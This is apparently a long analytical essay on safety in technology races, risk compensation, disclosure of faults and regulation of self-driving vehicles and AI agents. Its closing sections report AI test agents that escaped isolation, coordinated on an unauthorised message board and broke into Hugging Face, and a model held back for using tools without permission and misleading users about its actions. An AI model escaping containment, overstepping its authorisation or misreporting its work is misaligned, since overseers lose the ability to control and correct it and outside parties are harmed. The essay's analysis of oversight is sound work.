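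| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if nobody knows any | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Public information is very dangerous for the close pair but removes the risk entirely for the other pair, since the leader can be completely safe and still win. On average the two effects nearly cancel, and a change in enmity can determine which is larger. With e = 0.5, the average risk is 0 with no information, 0.33 when capabilities are private and 0.30 when they are public, so publishing them is slightly better than keeping them private. The number of rivals also matters, since five teams with full enmity have a risk of 0.70 even with no information.

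Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In the model, each team chooses its precautions only once, whereas real developers might become more careful if they came to see their work as dangerous.

### When small leads don't decide the race

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the leader lose sometimes. With two competitors, a state whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability

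1 ÷ (1 + exp(−dk)),

where d is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if d is 1, 77% if d is 6, and 98% if d is 20.

This changes the result for public information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when d is above 6, and it is safer in less decisive races. A state that knows its rival is close gains little by cutting corners if luck will probably decide the race, so both states stay fairly careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners without knowing how far behind they are, and some of them would stop if capabilities were public. A state that learns only its own capability still never makes the race safer.

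Decisiveness probably rises as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it was spending far more to get one sooner. Nobody can measure decisiveness directly, though, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress may lead states to take risks for an advantage that doesn't exist.

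They also cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where better information might have helped. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

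But the United States then went on building, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Similarly, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, yet the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's failure became apparent. Knowing that a rival is weak removes one reason to race, but states may have others.

These results concern knowledge of capability. Every competitor in the models already knows how to be completely safe and decides only how much of its chance of winning to give up for safety. The models therefore give no reason to avoid studying why machines fail or to keep the findings from rivals.

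They suggest being open about capability early, while luck matters most, and whenever one developer is clearly ahead. Near the end of a close race, developers could show their progress to a regulator but not to each other. Even then, secrecy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can hinder the trust rivals need to agree to slow down. And if developers published their progress only when they were far apart, everyone could infer from their silence that the race was close.

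A leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard does not pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides may keep to such a pact without enforcement, but when the prize is large, whether they do depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Drivers who use up their safety gains

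Knowledge of how to make a machine safer can lead to a different problem, risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. If engineers double the strength of a delivery robot's brakes, for example, the company can run the robot 41% faster and still stop it in the same distance. The robot then makes more deliveries, but if its sensors miss someone, it hits them with twice as much energy as before.

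The best-known evidence comes from cars. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) found signs that American drivers had taken more risks since the government began to regulate car safety. In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that the 1966 rules requiring seat belts and other devices had led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed stayed about the same.

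Peltzman now calls that work "primitive" and says he would make a student redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect. If seat belts prevent 40–50% of deaths in accidents, as laboratory evidence suggests, drivers who wear them would need to have 67–100% more accidents of the same kind to cancel the benefit.

Most later studies that measured the effect in cars found a smaller one. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) detected some compensation, but the devices appeared to save far more lives than were lost to it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no compensation.

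Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists provide a more direct test, because a driver's seat belt can affect them only by changing how the driver drives. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used records from every American state between 1983 and 1997. As more people wore belts, fewer people died inside cars, and deaths among people outside them did not change significantly. Cohen and Einav reproduced the earlier finding that belts endangered others, but it disappeared once they accounted for people being more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous.

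Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 1,500 to 3,000 deaths a year, fewer than the government's figure of 5,536. Some of that gap could come from drivers taking more risks when belted, an effect too small to show up in pedestrian deaths.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) came closer to Peltzman's original result. It studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State, of whom 271 had switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. But the sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

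People may compensate more for safety improvements when they are competing. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than commuters do, because driving faster may win them a race rather than save them a few minutes.

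Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most research on car safety can't settle the matter, because it uses police reports and so leaves out everyone who avoided a crash. They expect driverless cars to make measurement easier, since the person inside becomes a passenger who no longer chooses how to drive. The choice doesn't disappear, however. Engineers at the company now set the speed and the distance to the car in front, and their employer has competitors. (Where a person still supervises the machine, overtrust can have a similar effect.)

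### Developers who use up theirs

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines when states in a race would respond to safer technology by taking more risk. In the model, two states compete for an advantage from a new technology, and each gradually learns more about it. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

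In one example, enmity is low and the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The states' behavior depends on how dangerous the powerful version is.

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys the powerful version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Wait while one of them is ahead, and deploy the cautious version if they draw level |
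| About 17–20% | The leader deploys the cautious version and the laggard waits, but both deploy the powerful version if they draw level |
| Below about 17% | Always deploy the most powerful version they can |

Suppose researchers reduce the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16%. Both states now deploy it and no longer wait. The risk of each deployment rises from 5% to 16%, and the race as a whole becomes more likely to end in disaster. Once the danger is below 17%, every further reduction helps, because the states are already taking all the risk they can.

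The effect of safety research therefore depends on how the developers were already behaving. A modest improvement in safety may tempt them to use a powerful version of the system that they had been avoiding because of its danger, but it makes everyone safer if they were already using that version. Developers are more likely to be using it already when enmity between them is high, so safety research is more reliably useful between bitter rivals than between friendly ones.

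In the same model, the most dangerous competitor may be a laggard that is desperate to win and has a realistic chance. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, so the risk to both sides may fall. A laggard with little chance of winning usually stays out of the race, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model of AI companies, developed by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others. In this model, competition can cancel out a safety gain entirely, leaving AI systems as risky as before. But safety improvements always help when companies are so close to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much. The announcement treats a net increase in danger as an unlikely special case because it requires restrictive assumptions about how the improvement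 works and how competitors win.

So even these closely related models differ on how much a safety improvement could backfire. They also describe incentives and include no data on what developers do. The AI models that companies released in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse may be an example of this backfiring. The safeguards reduced the danger if the companies would have released the models anyway, but may have increased it if the companies went ahead only because of the safeguards.

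Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version safer, to encourage developers to choose it. The second suggestion seems easier to follow, because nobody knows where the 17% threshold lies for a real system. A researcher who guesses wrongly and withholds a result leaves people exposed to machines already in use. Delay is easiest to justify when developers are visibly holding back and the improvement is small. Otherwise, the sensible default is to tell every developer, including rivals, since a disaster caused by any of them could harm everyone.

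### Faults that somebody wants to trigger

Knowing how a machine fails can help people who want it to fail. A pattern that makes a delivery robot misjudge a kerb might appear by chance once in a million crossings, and a company could reasonably accept that risk. But anyone who knows the pattern can print it and stick it on every kerb in a street. The failure rate from testing is then a poor guide to failures in use, because the number of failures depends on how many people know about the fault and want to exploit it.

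Knowledge of this kind is particularly easy to misuse when it is itself the weapon, as with the code of a cyberweapon. Someone who steals the code does not need the materials and factory required to build a missile from a stolen design. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the American government. Publishing the gene sequences of Ebola and other deadly pathogens raised similar fears, though making a pathogen from its sequence also takes skill.

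The argument for disclosing a fault is that attackers may find it anyway, and secrecy leaves everybody else unprepared. Other makers may not know that their systems have the same fault. Customers can't take precautions against a danger they haven't heard of, and a company that can keep a fault secret has less reason to repair it.

Both arguments depend on how long a repair takes and what happens in the meantime. Suppose people who know about the kerb pattern would cause ten falls a month, a repair takes one month, and attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering the pattern themselves.

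- If the company publishes the pattern at once, it can expect about ten falls before the repair is ready.
- If it tells only the other makers, repairs the fault and then publishes, it can expect at most half a fall, provided that nobody leaks the secret.
- If it keeps quiet and repairs nothing, there is a 46% chance that attackers will find the pattern within a year. After that there will be ten falls a month for as long as the fault remains.

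Keeping a fault secret for a short time is valuable if engineers use that time to repair it. Security researchers often tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. Without a deadline, a company could go on promising a repair indefinitely.

Many faults need no secrecy at all, because nobody could do much harm by knowing about them.

| What engineers have learned | Who could misuse it | Whom to tell |
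|---|---|---|
| Robots fall at wet kerbs | Almost nobody, since an attacker can't make it rain | Everyone, at once |
| A printed pattern makes robots misjudge kerbs, and an update can fix this | Anyone with a printer | Affected makers and the regulator first, then everyone once the robots have the update |
| A certain wording defeats the safeguards of an AI model that anyone can download | Anyone with a copy | Developers and people who defend against misuse get the wording, and the public learns only that the safeguards can fail |

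The last case is the hardest. No update can reach every copy of the model, so a delay doesn't end the danger. Even then, people deciding whether to release a similar model need to know that its safeguards might fail.

Most of what an incident report contains belongs in the first row. The published report on the Tempe crash, for example, included several things for other developers to check and little that would help an attacker. A report can usually describe the conditions and cause of a failure without including the exact steps needed to reproduce it as an attack.

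A company can also use the possibility of misuse as an excuse to hide an embarrassing fault. Outsiders who see only a redacted report can't tell whether the missing paragraph would have helped an attacker or helped victims sue. An independent investigator who has read the full report can, so the company should not decide alone what to leave out.

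## Rules that tie permission and oversight to what is known

An investigator can read a company's full incident report only if the company shares it, and a company has reasons to withhold a report that reveals an embarrassing fault. Governments can deal with this by making disclosure a condition of permission. A maker that wants to put its machine on public roads then has to show what it knows about the machine, and can't deploy it there if it doesn't show enough. It is hard to decide how much is enough for a machine that chooses its own actions.

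### Why a fixed test doesn't work

Most rules for vehicles are performance standards. A regulator testing brakes names a speed and a road surface, sets a maximum stopping distance and passes every car that stops within it. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this works only when somebody knows the conditions of use in advance. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic suit a steady speed. An autonomous vehicle has to identify the situation itself, such as an ordinary street, roadworks or the scene of a crash, and select a behaviour to match. Nobody can set a pass mark for recognising every situation without a list of the situations, and London and Danks doubt that such a standard is possible.

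The human driving test has the same gap. An examiner watches a learner drive on a few streets and relies on the learner's common sense, which software may lack, for all the others.

London and Danks think a new autonomous vehicle is more like a new drug. In both cases, developers know that something works without knowing all the conditions it depends on, and the surroundings keep changing. London and Danks therefore propose a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs after a series of trials. The regulator would approve the hardware, software and operating domain together, as what they call an ensemble.

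### One truck through the stages

Their example is a truck that carries parcels from an airport or freight terminal to a few depots along controlled roads. If the company wants the same truck to deliver to any address in the city, that is a new ensemble and needs new approval, even though the truck's hardware and software haven't changed.

Early testing takes place in simulation and on closed tracks, where engineers try to make the truck fail. They might block its usual road and find that it can't follow a detour. The company must then either teach it to navigate other routes or run it only when its approved routes are open. By the end of this stage, the company should have a written account of the conditions in which the truck works and those in which it probably doesn't, and the regulator gets a copy.

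In transitional testing, the truck drives on real roads under close watch. Testing begins in easy conditions, perhaps on dry Sunday mornings, and moves to harder ones. Engineers choose trips that test particular predictions, because a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" omits where the truck drove and is therefore, according to London and Danks, relatively uninformative.

The company also counts surprises, which are situations missing from its written account. I. J. Good published a way to use such counts in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If m kinds of surprise have each occurred exactly once in n trips, the chance that the next trip brings a kind never seen before is about m/n. If 12 kinds have each occurred exactly once in the truck's first 2,000 trips, the chance is 12/2,000, or about one in 170, which is probably too high for a truck with nobody on board.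 If only three kinds have occurred exactly once after 10,000 trips, the chance is about one in 3,300. The estimate assumes that later trips resemble earlier ones.

In confirmatory testing, the truck makes ordinary deliveries while trained engineers supervise it, log every intervention and trace its cause. This measures how reliable the truck is across the whole domain. If the engineers change something to fix a fault, they may have to repeat earlier tests. After approval, the company keeps reporting, as drug makers report side effects, and the regulator can order changes.

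### Cost, delay and consent

London and Danks concede that their scheme would slow some development, but they argue that people accept the same delay for drugs, because patients can't judge a drug for themselves and a bad one can kill. Customers can punish the maker of an unreliable phone by buying from a competitor, but a pedestrian has no such power over the maker of an autonomous truck.

That reply leaves out the people a safer machine would have saved in the meantime. They were the reason RAND warned against waiting for nearly perfect cars, so the length of the delay matters. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state would let companies test and deploy heavy driverless trucks for the first time. A company has to complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then 500,000 without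 one, or a million in total, according to Trucking Dive. A company with twenty trucks, each covering 500 miles a day, would finish a phase in 50 days, while a company with two would need 500 days, so a rule of this kind favours large companies.

According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, only 100,000 of the 500,000 miles have to be driven in California; the rest can be driven in other states, at least 26 of which have less prescriptive rules than California.

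Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. Days earlier the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (see also CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). An association of independent truckers takes the milder position that autonomous trucks have not yet been shown to be safe at scale (Land Line, *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). That is a good argument for allowing the trucks in stages but a poor one for a ban, which would also prevent the testing that could show whether they are safe. The union's members may also lose their jobs to the trucks, which better safety evidence would not prevent.

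Consent is a harder problem, as van de Poel found with new technology in general. London and Danks accept that other drivers, unlike patients in a drug trial, never volunteered. They answer that developers can't learn everything in a laboratory, so it is better to have a regulator who watches the experiment and can stop it. They are less confident that anyone will create one. The benefits would be spread thinly over the public, while the burden would fall on a few developers, who would have good reason to oppose the regulator or try to gain influence over it.

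### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence such as the results of staged trials, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The truck's safety case might start from the claim that it can carry parcels between the airport and four depots without unreasonable risk. It would support that claim with narrower ones, each needing its own evidence, for example that the truck detects people in time to stop and that it detects when it has left its approved roads.

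UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is built around this idea. It requires a safety case, lists many hazards and mistakes that the case must consider, and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass marks for driving. Companies must also monitor indicators that would show a claim to be false. If the company claims in its safety case that the truck detects pedestrians from 60 metres away, every pedestrian detected only at a shorter distance counts against the claim, even when nobody is hurt. Such an indicator could reveal robotaxis passing stopped school buses, which crash rates miss, but only if the company had thought to make a claim about school buses.

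The weakness of safety cases is that a long argument can rest on many assumptions. If it needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). People who want a system to be judged safe may not look hard for a false assumption. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. It had a recent safety case, but in his official review of 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors. He concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. The work had become a paperwork exercise, and they missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft.

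### Who has to understand the argument

Bloomfield fears that safety cases in general are drifting the same way. In its guidance, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a safety case as a way for people to show they understand a plant's risks. He would apply this approach to other decisions with serious consequences, so that whoever approves a system has to understand the risks well enough to decide and accept responsibility.

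He proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis is a written justification that the available understanding is enough for one particular decision. It sets out the evidence, the deliberate simplifications, the remaining doubts and what would overturn the conclusion. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each person involved explains what they understand and why that is enough for their role. The truck company's safety director might write that the pedestrian figures come from dry roads, so the decision depends on keeping the truck in its depot when it rains. A colleague who knows that the depot's rain sensor is unreliable can then object.

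Bloomfield also wants reviewers to mention any unease they can't yet explain, since it may point to an unexamined assumption. He warns against forcing an unprecedented event into familiar categories, which is roughly what de Havilland did when it repaired everything on the Comet except its cabin.

The danger is that these become two more forms to fill in. A language model could write a fluent Personal Understanding Statement for a director who doesn't understand the system. Bloomfield plans to test the proposal's burdens as well as its benefits in trials. Until there are results, the simplest safeguard is probably to question the director in person, without the document.

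In *Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026), Dykstra assumes that no person or organisation will ever fully understand an AI agent, and sets six conditions for using one responsibly anyway. One of the paper's examples is an agent that defends a company's network by blocking suspicious users and changing security settings.

| Condition | What it could mean for the network agent |
|---|---|
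| Stated scope and assumptions | The agent deals with stolen passwords and assumes that certain log-ins are hostile |
| Evidence that people can inspect | Logs show why it blocked each user |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepted the remaining risk |
| Visible unknowns | A register records that nobody has tested it during a power failure |
| Ability to act | The operator on duty can undo a block |
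| Maintenance over time | A software update triggers a review of the old evidence |

The operator needs to know what the agent is doing now and how to stop it. An auditor needs the claims, the evidence and their limits. A user who has been locked out needs to know how to appeal.

Dykstra also argues that an agent shouldn't control the evidence about itself. If it writes a repair, writes the tests, summarises the results and declares them sufficient, the company has only the agent's own claim that the repair works. Tests that existed beforehand and that the agent cannot edit are better evidence, as are checks by people or tools under separate control. However, two models with the same data and instructions may make the same mistakes.

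Companies have always relied on people whose work they couldn't fully check. Dykstra argues that agents are different because human colleagues can be held to account, work at a speed that others can review and often admit to being unsure. None of this is reliably true of an agent, and a stranger may be able to redirect it by planting instructions in a web page it reads.

The six conditions are argued from examples and haven't been tested as a method, and Dykstra accepts that a register of unknowns will be incomplete. They also don't determine how much understanding is enough. A company could meet all six while honestly recording that nobody knows whether its agent works. A rule can't protect anyone unless it also requires permission to be refused in such a case.

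### Rules for vehicles and medical devices

California comes closest to the scheme that London and Danks proposed. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying to deploy light driverless vehicles must first test them without a driver for at least 50,000 miles across their intended domain, normally after testing them with a safety driver. That distance can expose a very dangerous car but is too short to show that a car is safe, so the rest of the application has to show that. A car that caused injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's comparison would have an 83% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without one, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance.

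The company therefore also reports crashes, hard braking and vehicles that got stuck, and describes its safety case. A January 2026 draft of the state's companion rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines a safety case as a structured argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The department decides whether the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk. It may consult outside experts, though the $3,275 application fee would not pay for much of their time. The department receives only a description of the safety case and of the evidence. It can ask for more, but London and Danks wanted a regulator with the power to compel every piece of data from design onwards.

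If a fleet performs badly, the department can reduce its size, area or hours, or require test drivers in the cars again. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing that it has dealt with the cause. Partial restrictions are better than a choice between full permission and none, because a regulator may hesitate to close a whole service over one fault. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies must also meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules don't change.

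California's rules on changes are weaker. A company must apply again before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, drops a weather restriction, adds a vehicle model or changes its hours. New driving software isn't on the list. London and Danks would reassess the ensemble after any change. That would be very slow for companies that revise their software every month, but California's list leaves the company to judge whether a revision is minor. Boeing had much the same freedom to present MCAS as a small change.

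American federal rules require less before a vehicle goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and no federal agency approves the model first. There is no federal test of how well software drives, partly because states have traditionally handled driving licences. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports, investigates defects and can require recalls. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a policy meant to speed up deployment, with lighter crash reporting and easier exemptions from standards written for cars with drivers. Under this system regulators learn from failures, as they do in aviation, but after the public has been exposed to the risk.

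In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a vehicle legally drive itself only once the government has authorised it. The Act requires safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it is a crime to give regulators false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. In June 2025 the government said it would put the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and permit small passenger pilots from spring 2026. Much depends on the detailed regulations, since "careful and competent" doesn't settle what evidence would prove that a vehicle meets the standard.

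The FDA has the most developed rules for software that changes after approval. Under a 2022 law, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a separate set of images. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Anything outside the plan may need a new application.

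Such a plan settles in advance which decision will follow from each result, so a manager under pressure can't reinterpret a poor result later. But if the company can try as often as it likes, a version that is too weak may pass by luck. If each weak version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh images for each. The plan also covers only changes the company foresaw, so it suits a scanner program better than a car that may encounter a new kind of junction.

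| | Evidence before use | Who checks it | What reduces supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Test miles, incident reports and a description of the safety case | The state department, with outside experts if it wants them | Completing a phase of tests allows the next, with no driver and then with paying customers |
| US federal rules | The maker's own certificate that the vehicle meets equipment standards | No agency before sale | The maker decides, within state law |
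| UK Act of 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle meets the legal test for driving itself | The government | Authorisation, which settles whether a person must be ready to take over |
| FDA change plans | Evidence for the device, and a test for each planned change | The FDA | Passing the agreed test replaces a new application |

### Thresholds for general AI agents

A general AI agent can write programs, read web pages and send messages for almost any purpose, so its developers can't define its operating domain by place or weather, as they could for a self-driving car. The nearest equivalent is the set of tools and accounts the agent is allowed to use.

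Developers mostly tie their precautions to what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computers. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full abilities.

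This resembles a staged permit, since a more dangerous system requires more evidence about its safeguards. But capability tests show only what a model did when prompted in a particular way, and a better-designed test might draw out more capability. Developers therefore sometimes apply the safeguards for a capability level when they can't rule out that a model has reached it. Each developer also writes its own rule, runs the test and grades the result, and it can change the rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic changed its rule in February, giving up a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company was worried about falling behind, as models of races between developers would predict.

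In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs as well as before release. That would move the decision to before the model exists, when nobody can be sure what it will be able to do. Without evidence about the model's behaviour, the safety case would have to rest mainly on containment, such as limits on what the model can reach and alarms that go off if it exceeds them.

### When isolation failed

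An incident in July had shown how such an argument can fail. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

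The agents had not been released, so a rule that applies only at release would not have covered them. The test still exposed the public, because a laboratory test that reaches other people's computers is in effect a deployment. In London and Danks's terms, the test track was not closed. A logically valid safety case for the test could still have failed, because the claim that the agents were isolated was false.

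The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Dykstra proposes a measure, invalidation latency, for this kind of delay between an assumption becoming false and people responding. Here the delay was about nine days, which is long enough for agents to do a great deal.

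A safety case for a test like this should treat isolation as a claim that needs its own evidence. Before the test, people motivated to find flaws in the barrier could try to get through it. During the test, the system could automatically stop every agent if it detected an unexpected connection, which would serve the same purpose as UL 4600's indicators, which are meant to show when a claim no longer holds. The company could also start with ten agents instead of more than a thousand. None of these measures requires understanding why the agents tried to escape.

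### The model that OpenAI held back

The second test of these ideas came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, in The Citizen, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what it had done.

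Acting without permission and misreporting those actions make each other worse. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that OpenAI designed a new ChatGPT model not to give up when it met an obstacle. In tests it sometimes tried to use tools without permission, and it was more inclined to mislead people about its actions. Users supervise an agent partly by reading its account of the work, so if it oversteps and then misreports what it did, they lack the evidence they would need to stop it.

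OpenAI's documentation, as Origo describes it, shows that GPT-6 Astra complied with more restrictions than the model before it, but GPT-6.1 then did worse on some measures. This supports London and Danks's view that a changed system needs new tests.

The decision counts in favour of internal thresholds. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, but it cancelled the release because of what its tests found, and announced this a day before its annual developer conference. It may still use the underlying model for further training, in which case the work would not be wasted.

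But one cancelled release doesn't show how reliable the threshold is, because nobody outside the company knows how many faulty models have passed it. Jain described the company's bar as "extremely high", which doesn't specify what result would have met it. When California turns down a truck company, the department has to give its refusal in writing, and the company can demand a hearing. OpenAI, by contrast, set its own standard, applied it to its own product and could have decided the other way on the same evidence.
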